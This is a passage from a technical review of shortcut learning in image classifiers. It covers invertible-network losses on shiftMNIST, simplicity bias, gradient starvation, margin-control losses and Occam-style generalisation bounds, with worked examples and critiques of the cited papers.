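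This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's assumptions fail after the shift. If the pixel disappears and the network treats its absence as class 0, the difference becomes the class of the digit. The nuisance variables then gain 3.32 bits of information about the class, which violates the assumption of no new information. If the cue is random instead, neither the cue nor the difference reveals the digit alone, but the two together do, which violates the assumption of no synergy.

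Jacobsen and colleagues write that removing or randomising the cue ensures that there is no synergy between the digit and the cue. That is reasonable for the features in the picture, but the theorem requires that there be none between *s* and *n*, which can be any combination of those features that the network computes. An additive coupling block adds a function of one part of the representation to another part, or subtracts it, so a network like this is plausible.

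Metamers made from training pictures wouldn't expose the problem, because the difference is 0 in all of these pictures and exchanging nuisance variables between them would change only the handwriting. Metamers made from pictures with mismatched cues would, but making them requires knowing what the cue is.

The cue and the digit's class always have the same value in training, so a loss based on how informative each one is about the label can't favour the digit. If independence cross-entropy helps in practice, that is probably partly because of which of the many possible solutions the network finds easiest to learn.

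### Results on shiftMNIST

It did help. The table gives the errors on the shifted tests, with the earlier cross-entropy results for comparison.

| Dataset | ResNet, cross-entropy | Invertible network, cross-entropy | Invertible network, independence cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 73.80% | 57.09% | 34.73% |
| Textured | 87.83% | 73.71% | 59.99% |

The paper reports that the new loss reduced error by up to about 38 percentage points on the pixel version and 28 on the textured version. These figures compare an invertible network trained with the new loss to a ResNet trained with cross-entropy, so they combine the effects of the loss and the architecture. When both networks were invertible, the new loss reduced error by 22.36 points on the pixel version and 13.72 on the textured version. The paper prints the larger pixel reduction as 38.33 points, but the error rates beside it differ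 by 39.07.

An improvement of 22 points is still large. If the network identifies some digits by shape and guesses the rest, the share it identifies rose from 37% to 61% on the pixel version and from 18% to 33% on the textured version. The new loss barely raised the error on the training pictures, which was 0.02% with the pixel and 0.53% with textures. On ordinary MNIST, test errors were about the same with both losses.

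The network still makes too many errors for the theorem's conclusion to explain its behaviour. On the pixel version, a network that had learned the digit independently of the pixel could have scored nearly as well as on ordinary MNIST, but this one misclassified about a third of the pictures. On the textured test, a network that gave texture and digit equal weight would get about 55% right, but this one got 40.01%. The error rates can't show whether the nuisance variables kept some label information, the theorem's other assumptions failed, or the logits contained the digit but it didn't decide the output.

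They also can't separate the effect of the nuisance classifier from that of the likelihood term, because Jacobsen and colleagues added both at once. Training a network with only cross-entropy and the likelihood term would settle this. The likelihood term makes the network model the digits' appearance, which might by itself reduce the network's reliance on the cue.

### Later losses built on the same idea

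Shen and colleagues proposed an alternative that doesn't require an invertible network. An ordinary network loses information from layer to layer, so they added a loss that encourages each convolutional layer to preserve information from the one before. For each pair of neighbouring layers, a small extra network is trained to classify whether two sets of feature values belong together or come from different places. Training the main network to make this task easier keeps the two layers' features related. The extra networks are needed only during training.

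On the textured dataset, the version chosen for digit accuracy classified 54.54% of test pictures by digit and 40.41% by texture. The version chosen for texture accuracy scored 31.78% by digit and 69.00% by texture. The same network without the added loss scored only 12% by digit.

Shen and colleagues conclude that their method also outperforms independence cross-entropy, but the comparison is weak. They took that method's 40.01% digit accuracy from the original paper instead of training its network on their own dataset. Their own higher score also depends on using images with randomized textures to choose the stage of training, which someone who didn't know about the cue could not do. When they chose the stage by texture, their digit accuracy was below 40.01%.

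Jeong and colleagues kept the nuisance classifier but replaced the invertible network with an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. Their encoder produces a representation *z* for classification and a nuisance representation *n*, and a decoder reconstructs the picture from both. Another added network encourages *z* and *n* to be independent. They considered it potentially unstable to train the encoder to maximise the nuisance classifier's loss, so they instead trained it to make that classifier give every class the same probability. This removes the encoder's incentive to make the nuisance classifier confidently wrong.

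Their version of the theorem, Lemma 1, concludes that *z* contains all the label information. It assumes that the shifted picture is as informative about the label as the original, that *z* and *n* together determine the label, that *n* alone reveals nothing about it, and that *z* and *n* are independent. The conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions. Suppose *z* is a random cue and *n* is the digit's class minus the cue's class, modulo 10. All the assumptions then hold for shifted pictures, but *z* reveals nothing about the digit. The lemma also needs an assumption like the no-synergy condition in Theorem 6, which independence between *z* and *n* doesn't guarantee.

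An autoencoder also provides less incentive to use the digit than an invertible network, because it only has to reconstruct pictures like those in training. If the pixel always matches the digit, a decoder can draw the right digit from the class the pixel indicates and a description of the handwriting. Jeong and colleagues criticise an earlier method, DisenIB, because its classification features could contain nothing but a few shortcuts even when training fully succeeds. The same criticism applies to their own method when the cue is perfectly reliable.

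The cues in real photographs are seldom that reliable, and the method did help somewhat there. It reduced the average error from 16.0% to 12.3% on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. That comparison included four other methods based on the information bottleneck, but not independence cross-entropy.

A test with altered backgrounds is closer to shiftMNIST. Jeong and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet and measured how much accuracy fell when an object's background came from a random class instead of its own. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points with ordinary training and 7.8 with the new method. For the larger one, it fell by 7.3 and 7.1 points, so most of both models' dependence on the background remained.

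## How gradient training comes to prefer one feature over another

Either the cue or the core feature can bring the cross-entropy loss close to zero, so the choice between them must come from how training lowers the loss. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2020. They disagree about whether the preference comes mainly from the order in which a network learns features, from the loss, or from the data. As a result, they also disagree about whether a different loss would remove the preference.

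### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They generated artificial data with one potential shortcut feature and one core feature so that they could vary the two properties independently.

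Each example had a class, −1 or +1, and a value for each feature drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean was +μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1, so the sign of the value was the best guess at the class from that feature alone. This guess is right 90% of the time when μ is 1.28 and 85% when μ is 1.04. The core feature's predictivity, meaning the accuracy of this guess, was always 90%, and the shortcut feature's was at most 90%.

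The model saw a list of 100 numbers that mixed the two features. Hermann and colleagues multiplied each feature's value by its own random direction in 100-dimensional space and added the results. They could make a feature more or less available in two ways:

- **Amplification** multiplies a feature's contribution by a constant, which is like making a mark brighter or repeating it in many pixels.
- **Nesting** passes a feature's contribution through the layers of a random network, which the model then has to undo.

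Each trained model was tested on a 30-by-30 grid of feature values to measure its reliance on the shortcut. Reliance is 1 if the model's decisions follow only the shortcut, −1 if they follow only the core feature, and 0 if they follow both equally. Shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier, because some use of the shortcut can be optimal. With predictivities of 85% and 90% and the correlation used in the experiments, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut.

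When the features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias increased with the number of layers and was larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

Part of the theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another and is nearly fixed for a very wide network. Hermann and colleagues proved that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features, however much one is amplified. A network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. By this formula, an 85% predictive feature overtakes a 90% predictive one when its amplification is more than 1.24 times as large. The proof assumes tightly clustered data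 and approximates the kernel, and the difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

### How one pixel can compete with a whole digit

Amplification seems to favour large objects. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was less predictive. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, put a patch in the corner of MNIST digits and measured how well the patch label matched the strongest directions of the network's tangent kernel. This measure of availability increased as the patch grew from one pixel to 7 by 7. A network should therefore tend to rely more on larger features than on a single pixel.

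A linear classifier with ten outputs shows why the pixel affects training more than its size suggests, although size still matters. With all weights at zero, every class has a probability of 0.1. Suppose a pixel of brightness 1 marks every 3 and no other digit, and each digit makes up a tenth of the data. The slope of the loss for the weight from that pixel to the logit for "3" is 0.1 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.09. A stroke pixel that is lit in 60% of 3s and 40% of all pictures has a slope of only −0.02, because it is often lit in other digits too.

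The weight on the marker pixel therefore changes 4.5 times as fast as the weight on a stroke pixel. But if a 3 contains 50 such stroke pixels, their combined effect on the logit for 3 after the first step is about 11 times that of the marker. The digit has the advantage at first, which fits what Dragutinović and colleagues found: a small network trained with SGD learned the digits before it relied much on the marker.

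Brightness can reverse this. If a pixel is twice as bright, its weight changes twice as fast and each unit of weight has twice the effect, so the pixel contributes four times as much. In this example, a brightness of about 3.3 would make the single pixel contribute as much as the 50 stroke pixels combined.

A planted pixel has much weaker competition in photographs. A cat can be light or dark and can appear almost anywhere, so no single ordinary pixel is a good predictor of whether a photograph shows one, and the training updates to that pixel's weight from different photographs largely cancel. The planted pixel pushes the same weight in the same direction every time. This may explain why the CIFAR-10 networks depended on it so heavily, and why Wu and colleagues got a stronger effect by choosing a pixel whose change was large and consistent across a class. Availability depends on both how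 directly the label can be read from a feature and how much of the picture the feature covers.

### A simple feature beside a complex one

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with two features of nearly equal size. Each picture in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset has a digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the other. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures.

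Replacing one half of each image with the same half of a randomly chosen image removes that half's connection to the label, which shows whether a network was using it. Four common convolutional networks, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, did no better than chance when the digit half was random, but their outputs hardly changed when the photograph half was random. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* repeated the test in 2026 and found an accuracy of about 48% with random digits and 99.9% with random photographs.

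The networks could have learned to use the photographs, since GoogLeNet classified cars and trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. But that figure also means that the digits predicted the labels of new images from the same source more accurately than the photographs did, so MNIST-CIFAR alone does not show that networks give up accuracy for simplicity.

Shah and colleagues showed with artificial data that networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict the label better. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) instead measures simplicity by description length. In Shah and colleagues' data, one feature needed only a single straight boundary but was 95%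 predictive. The others were fully predictive, but their classes alternated across seven bands. Networks trained on all the features reached about 95% test accuracy and did just as well when the complex features were random. When the simple feature was left out of training, the same networks reached 100%.

Suppose a simple feature is 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, while a complex feature is either −1 or 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. In a linear model, every example pushes the simple feature's weight up. Examples where the complex feature is 1 push its weight up, and those where it is −1 push it down equally, so the weight stays near zero and the model relies on the simple feature. A ReLU network can eventually learn the complex feature, but this requires several units to work together. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*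 (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which the gradients for the simple feature build up steadily and those for the complex one fluctuate.

Simple networks also learn the features of natural images in a particular order. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found that these networks first used correlations between pairs of pixels, and only later used the information that defines edges.

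It is less clear whether a network that relies on the digits in MNIST-CIFAR still contains usable information about the vehicles. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, split the weights of a small fully connected network into directions ordered by strength. After ordinary training, the two strongest directions in the first layer detected digits and had little signal in the photograph half of the image. Yunis then trained new networks in rounds, each time blocking the three strongest directions that each layer had learned in earlier rounds. Swapping the two kinds of vehicle barely changed the output in the first rounds but produced errors of more than 60% in later ones.

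This shows that the network can learn something from the photographs once the digit directions are unavailable. It does not show that the original network had learned it, because every round started from new weights. Yunis also trained linear classifiers to tell cars from trucks using the networks' middle layers. They were 65.1% accurate for early rounds and 69.3% accurate for later ones. The early figure is above the 50% expected by chance, but Yunis notes that both figures are probably inflated because the linear classifier was nearly as large as the network. The comparison also lacks a network with random weights, which might score above 50% too.

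The optimiser also affects which feature a model learns, though not always in the same direction. For a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam learned much more from the photographs than SGD did. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam could do worse than SGD when the cue was a single pixel. They explain that SGD learns the stronger feature first. This fits both results, because the digit is both the cue and the stronger feature in MNIST-CIFAR.

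### Gradient starvation

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues argue that a network that learns the cue first often can't learn the core feature later, because an example it already classifies confidently contributes very little to the gradient. Without this effect, the network could use the rest of training to learn the core feature.

The effect appears in logistic regression with two features. Suppose the cue is 4 for one class and −4 for the other, and the core feature is 1 and −1. The score is *w*₁ times the cue plus *w*₂ times the core feature. An example's margin is its score multiplied by its label, so here every example has the same margin:

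*m* = 4*w*₁ + *w*₂.

The loss is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)), and gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

*w*₁: 4/(1 + e^*m*), and *w*₂: 1/(1 + e^*m*).

If both weights start at zero, *w*₁ is always four times *w*₂. The cue is also four times as large as the core feature, so it supplies 16/17 of the margin. The push on *w*₂ falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 when the margin reaches 5, and *w*₂ is then 0.29. With the same amount of training and no cue, *w*₂ would have reached 2.07.

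Without the cue, this model's score is still 0.29 in the right direction, so it answers correctly. Starvation leaves the core feature weak but not absent. But in a real picture, many other things affect the score, and they can easily outweigh a contribution of 0.29.

Pezeshki and colleagues formalise this with the tangent kernel approximation, dividing the network's behaviour into independent directions, which they call features. Each feature has a strength, and the network's response to a feature measures how much it contributes to correct scores. One feature starves another if increasing the first one's strength lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens with cross-entropy and weight decay when there are two classes and two features of different strength that are slightly coupled, meaning that some examples contain both.

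Two things limit how directly the theorem explains the planted pixel. First, Hermann and colleagues point out that a feature's strength combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem cannot separate their effects. Second, when the cue and core feature always agree, as in the example above, they form a single direction in this analysis, so the theorem cannot describe competition between them.

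The simplest experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues used two classes of points in a plane, with a curved boundary between them. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units almost entirely stopped using the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not restore the curved boundary. They list excessive invariance among the consequences, since a point can move far from all the training data along the unused coordinate while the network's confidence stays high. They also note that gradient starvation can help when the dominant feature is still reliable in the test data, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that are only noise.

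### Why small weights favour the cue

Puli, Zhang and colleagues think that the order in which a model learns features is not the main cause of shortcut learning (*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, 2023). In their example, a linear model still prefers the cue even though the cue and the core feature are equally simple and the model has ample time to learn both.

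Each example has 300 inputs. One is the core feature, which exactly equals the label, −1 or +1, so a model that used only this feature would always be right. Another is the cue, which is 10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 90% of training examples. The other 298 are random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was under 40% on test data in which the cue matched the label only 10% of the time. The loss was around one billionth, so training had not got stuck.

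When a linear model trained with cross-entropy can separate the classes, gradient descent keeps enlarging its weights, and their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier. Of all the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the max-margin classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights.

Suppose the cue is wrong for just one of the 1,000 examples. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squares is 1. Another classifier gives the cue a weight of 0.15, which contributes 1.5 to the margin where the cue is right and −1.5 where it is wrong. It memorises the exception by adding weights that match that example's noise. Raising the example's margin from −1.5 to 1 adds only about 2.5²/298, or 0.02, to the sum of squares. These weights slightly raise or lower the other 999 margins, but the lowest is still likely to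 be about 1. The second classifier's sum of squares is about 0.04, compared with 1 for the first, so the max-margin rule strongly favours the cue plus memorised noise.

Puli and colleagues proved that this happens in general when the exceptions are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the cue is large enough. It can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

A large feature has an advantage when a perfect core feature makes the classes separable, because many solutions then classify every example correctly and the size of the weights determines which one training favors. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models are relatively unbiased, but their data had overlapping classes. No linear model could classify every example correctly, so the best weights were finite. In that case, making a feature ten times larger makes its best weight ten times smaller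 and leaves the predictions unchanged.

The preference for small weights may also explain two puzzling results from experiments that planted a pixel in photographs. Malhotra and colleagues found that weight decay lowered accuracy on pictures without the pixel. In the logistic example, the cue can produce a margin of 5 with a weight of 1.25, while the core feature needs a weight of 5, so a penalty on squared weights favours the cue. The second result is that networks already trained on ordinary photographs switched to the pixel when it was added. With weight decay, the logistic model has the same single best solution wherever training starts, and that solution relies mostly on the cue. Training therefore gradually replaces an old solution that already works with one that has smaller weights. Nobody has tested whether this happened in those networks.

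### Margin control and its limits

Puli and colleagues propose a loss that favours equal margins instead of large ones. In their linear task, the cue raises the margin of examples where it is right and lowers the margin of those where it is wrong. If there are more examples than input dimensions, noise cannot offset this difference for every example, so the margins can be equal only if the cue has no weight. They prove that the only classifier with equal margins uses the core feature alone.

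They call losses with this aim margin control. One of them, σ-stitch, matches cross-entropy up to a chosen margin and then rises again. If that margin is 1, an example with a margin of 3 has the same loss as one with a margin of −1. Another, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits. Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced it to reduce gradient starvation.

The table gives results for three datasets with less tidy cues. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the cue is the background, which mostly matches the type of bird. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is gender, which is correlated with hair colour in this dataset. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic online comments, and the cue is the mention of demographic groups. Each figure is the accuracy for the worst-classified combination of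 label and cue. Puli and colleagues chose the training settings for these results without using information about the cue.

| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Logarithmic penalty on large scores | 74.2% | 77.9% | 66.8% |
| σ-damp (reduces the effect of large margins) | 70.8% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |
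| σ-stitch | 76.7% | 74.5% | 66.0% |

Every version helped on every dataset, by 5 to 19 percentage points, although each figure averages only two runs. Some of the gain on CelebA came because these versions depended less on well-chosen settings. When Puli and colleagues used labels for the cue to choose the settings, cross-entropy reached 72.8% on CelebA, and the largest gain fell from 19 points to 10.

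The best cross-entropy settings on CelebA combined a high learning rate with strong weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that these settings kept margins from growing, much as their losses do. This need not conflict with weight decay favouring Malhotra and colleagues' planted pixel, which was never wrong in training. The CelebA cue is often wrong, so training has to balance those exceptions against the other examples.

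Margin control has the same limitation. In the logistic example, the cue is always right and all margins start equal. Any loss that depends only on the margin pushes *w*₁ four times as hard as *w*₂, so the cue still supplies 16/17 of the margin. Making the margins equal cannot distinguish between two features that always agree, and shiftMNIST had this kind of cue.

Lim and colleagues argue that margin control can fail even when there are exceptions. They treat a network's features as directions of the tangent kernel, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. With a squared-error loss, the error in a direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time multiplied by the learning rate. At t = 0.5, 0.7% of the error remains for an eigenvalue of 10 and 61% for an eigenvalue of 1. In their linear model, directions that match large groups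 of examples have larger eigenvalues, so the model learns the cue faster if most examples contain it.

Given enough time, the slower directions would catch up, so Lim and colleagues also calculated the fully trained solution. For groups whose average inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the weight on a group's direction has the size

*p*/(*v* + *p*),

where *p* is the group's share of the data and *v* is the variance of the examples around their group averages. Suppose one group has 90% of the data and another has 10%. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, so the imbalance hardly matters. With a variance of 1, they are 0.47 and 0.09, and the larger group has five times the influence.

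As the spectral decoupling penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights provably approach those of the squared-error solution. That solution can still favour the cue, so limiting the margin doesn't necessarily remove the preference.

This does not contradict Puli and colleagues' proof. In their task, the core feature equals the label exactly, with no variation, so a squared-error loss would also produce a model that uses only the core feature. Lim and colleagues' examples vary around each average, and a linear model usually can't give them all the same margin. Handwritten digits are more like Lim and colleagues' examples. Wolff and Wolff's results with the planted pixel are consistent with this, since their networks used the digit more when the training digits were more alike.

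The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Lim and colleagues report that shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels in a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and CelebA, but they chose those shortcut labels using the network's own predictions. Labels that match what a network has learned are likely to match its kernel too, so the result is partly circular.

### A proof for a network that learns its own features

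Assuming that a very wide network's kernel stays fixed leaves out how its internal features change during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, drop this assumption and analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The network is trained with ordinary SGD on fresh examples at every step, so it can't memorise exceptions as the linear model in Puli and colleagues' task did.

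Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all −1 or +1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own. The third number is the cue, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The rest are noise. LaBonte and Muthukumar call the examples where the cue matches the label the majority group and the others the minority group.

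Training has three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the cue takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The unit then pushes the score in the direction of the cue.
2. The weights on the cue grow exponentially. The weights for XOR also grow by a similar factor at each step, but the push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. For an input the size of an MNIST picture, √*d* is 28. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is almost always the cue's value.
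3. For most of the training time, the majority examples have large margins and contribute little to the gradient. The weights on the cue grow more slowly, and the push towards XOR shrinks exponentially as the margins increase. This is gradient starvation without the assumption of a fixed kernel.

The main theorem covers about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no cue. By the end, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group as *d* increases. The minority result corresponds to testing with a misplaced pixel, so it doesn't establish how the network would do if the cue were removed.

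The proof requires the fraction of exceptions, λ, to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so it must shrink as *d* grows. Only the third phase depends on this. If λ stays constant, the majority margins grow until the gradient from the few exceptions, which the network gets badly wrong, cancels the majority's gradient on the cue's weights. The cue then stops growing, and XOR can catch up. In a simplified version of the dynamics, this happens at a margin of ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 when 10% of examples are exceptions.

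LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this in simulations with 100 inputs. When λ was large enough, some hidden units learned XOR while others kept responding to the cue, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. They have not proved this for a full network, but their simplified model gives a growth rate for the XOR weights of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. So the network can take far longer to learn the core feature when exceptions are rare, even with unlimited examples.

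The theorem also shows that a network can come to prefer a very small cue, since the cue is only one of the *d* inputs and the core feature uses only two. But XOR is an extreme case, because no single input reveals the core feature. With digits, many individual pixels carry some information about the shape, and a network can begin to learn it from the first step. This may be why the networks Jacobsen and colleagues trained with a perfectly reliable pixel still classified some digits correctly after that pixel was removed.

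## Why the simplest rule that fits need not be robust

Gradient training often favours the cue because the cue is easy to learn, and a rule that is easy to learn is usually simple. Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Learning theorists have proved one version of this principle, and the proof applies to a rule that reads only the planted pixel, even though that rule fails on ordinary digits.

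### The argument from short rules to low error

The argument has three premises:

1. Few rules are short. In a fixed notation, *k* bits can state at most 2^*k* different rules.
2. A rule that is often wrong is unlikely to fit many training examples by luck.
3. Later examples come from the same source as the training examples.

There are so few short rules that probably none of the often-wrong ones will fit a large training set by luck. A short rule that does fit will therefore probably predict well on later examples, provided they come from the same source as the training set.

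Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) proved in *Occam's razor* that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the data is also an efficient way to learn to predict. *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter by Kearns and Vazirani, proves a version of this result for any finite set of rules.

Suppose a rule's error rate is above ε. It fits one random training image with a probability below 1 − ε, and all *N* independent images with a probability below (1 − ε)^*N*, which is less than e^(−ε*N*). The probability that at least one such rule in *H* fits all the images is then at most the number of rules, |*H*|, times e^(−ε*N*). Setting this product equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule in *H* that fits all the training images satisfies

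error ≤ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / *N*.

We must fix the set *H* before looking at the data. Otherwise we could choose a set containing only a rule that happens to fit.

### What the bound gives for the pixel rule

The pixel rule is a list of ten positions, one for each digit. An MNIST picture has 784 positions, so 10 bits are enough to state each one, and the whole list takes 100 bits. The set of all such lists has at most 2^100 members, and the natural logarithm of 2^100 is 69.3. With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.01, the bound is

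(69.3 + 4.6) / 60,000 ≈ 0.0012.

If one of these lists fits every training image, its error rate on new images with the pixel is therefore at most about 0.12%, with 99% confidence. Without the pixel, the same list gets about 90% of images wrong.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof's error rate is measured on images from the training source. There are still few short rules, and the list still didn't fit 60,000 images by luck. Only the premise that later images come from the same source is false here.

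The bound is still useful if only some of the later images differ. Suppose 5% of them lack the pixel and the rest come from the training source. Even if the rule got all of that 5% wrong, its total error would be at most about 5.1%. Its actual error would be about 4.5%. If every image lacks the pixel, the bound doesn't limit the error.

A rule that uses the shape of the digit gets a much weaker guarantee. Suppose a small network fits every training image using 10,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits. Its length is 80,000 bits, and the bound on its error rate is 92%, which is worse than guessing. The bound is only an upper limit, so the network might misclassify fewer than 1% of new images, with or without the pixel. But someone who ranked the two rules by their guarantees would choose the pixel rule.

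### Rare rules rather than simple ones

The proof does not depend on the rules being simple. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), a note by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, illustrates this with a set of very complicated rules. Shalizi numbers all possible rules in order and keeps only those whose number is *m*^(*m*^*m*) for some prime *m* no larger than *N*. For *m* = 5, this number has more than 2,000 digits, so nearly all the remaining rules are extremely long.

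With 60,000 training images, about 6,000 rules remain. If one of them fits all the images, the same formula limits its error to about 0.022%, a stronger guarantee than the pixel rule gets. The guarantee holds because the learner searched a small set, and requiring short rules is one way to make the set small. Shalizi points out that a random selection of about as many rules would work just as well, so the guarantee does not depend on "the rule for *m* = 5" being a short description.

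The guarantee also depends on choosing a suitable set of rules. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that a simpler set is better because its guarantees are better. But those guarantees are relative to the chosen set, so prior knowledge limits how far one should simplify. Someone who knows what digits are would never propose reading them from lists of pixel positions, however good the guarantee.

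In a follow-up paper on regularization, which trades some fit for simplicity, Sterkenburg argues that this trade is necessary for "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantees. That is a good reason to prefer simple rules when the aim is to trust a training score, but the pixel rule's training score also reliably predicts its performance on new images from the training source. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, likewise describe the original theorems' setting as constrained, with noiseless examples drawn independently from a single distribution.

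### When a longer rule is worth its length

The bound above covers only rules that fit every training image. Marty and colleagues' account of description length also covers rules with exceptions, so it can show when a learner should stop using the cue.

Imagine sending the training labels to someone who already has the pictures. The sender first states a rule that gives each picture a probability for every class, then uses extra bits to specify the labels that the rule leaves uncertain. Apart from a part that is the same for every rule, the expected number of bits is

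*cost = length of the rule + N × excess label cost per image*.

The excess label length is the average number of extra bits needed per label when using the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones. The sender states the rule once but specifies a label for every image. The shortest total message therefore tends to come from a short rule when there are few images and from an accurate one when there are many.

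When the cue is perfect, the pixel rule needs no excess bits to encode the labels. Suppose the digit rule needs none either, but is itself 10,000 bits longer. (This figure is invented, because nobody has measured the real gap.) The total description is then 10,000 bits shorter with the pixel rule, whether there are 60,000 images or 60 million, so more data of the same kind never closes the gap.

If the pixel is missing from 1% of the training images, the pixel rule doesn't determine their labels, and each of those labels takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits to encode. This averages about 0.033 bits per image over all the images, so the digit rule offsets its extra length after about 300,000 images, or five times the size of MNIST's training set.

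| Exceptions in the training images | Excess label cost of the pixel rule | Images needed to make up for 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | No number is enough |
| Pixel missing from 1% | 0.033 bits | 300,000 |
| Pixel wrong in 1% | 0.11 bits | 89,000 |
| Pixel missing from 10% | 0.33 bits | 30,000 |

A wrong pixel adds more bits than a missing one because nothing in the image marks it as an exception. The rule has to leave some probability for the other nine classes on every image, and each exception adds nearly 10 bits.

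These figures compare only two rules, and a combination of them may need fewer bits in total than either. Suppose a rule uses the pixel when it is present and reads the digit otherwise. Stating this rule takes about 100 bits more than stating the digit rule alone. If reading a digit leaves an average of 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the label, the combined rule leaves that uncertainty only on the 1% of images without the pixel, and the bits it saves make up for its extra length after about 10,000 images. So once the training set is large enough to justify learning the digits, the rule that needs the fewest bits uses both features.

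This combined rule would classify digits correctly without the pixel, but a misplaced pixel would always determine its answer. A few training images without the pixel could therefore teach a network to pass the removal test while leaving the shortcut in place.

### Measuring length by how quickly a network learns

No general method can compute the length of the shortest possible description of a rule, so Marty and colleagues estimate it with prequential coding. They train a network on a few examples and use it to predict the labels of the next ones. They count how many more bits it takes to encode those labels with this network than with the fully trained one, then add the new examples to the training set and repeat. If the difference averages 1 bit per example over the first 200 examples and 0.1 bits over the next 3,000, for instance, the estimated length is 200 + 300 = 500 bits.

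By this measure, a rule is short if the network learns it from few examples. Length then depends on the network as well as the rule, and is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability. The claim that networks choose short rules could become circular, meaning only that networks choose rules they learn quickly. Marty and colleagues largely avoid this problem by estimating each length from networks that could use only one feature, then predicting what new networks would do when several features were available.

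The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The images came from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to 280,000 digits. Marty and colleagues coloured each digit red or green and divided the images into two groups, or environments, in which the colours had opposite meanings. They could also add a watermark to the right-hand column of pixels, using a 32-bit pattern that belonged to only one of the groups.

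The first experiment had no watermark. One group supplied three quarters of the images, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit always predicted it. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on the digit when it was larger, as the account predicts. A rule based on colour needs 0.81 bits per image to encode its exceptions, and this total grows quickly as the training set gets larger.

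### When more data makes a network less robust

The second experiment had the opposite result. The two groups were the same size, so colour alone could not predict the label. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit could predict at most 85% of them. Each group had 50 watermark patterns. A network that memorised all 100 could identify an image's group, then use the colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones.

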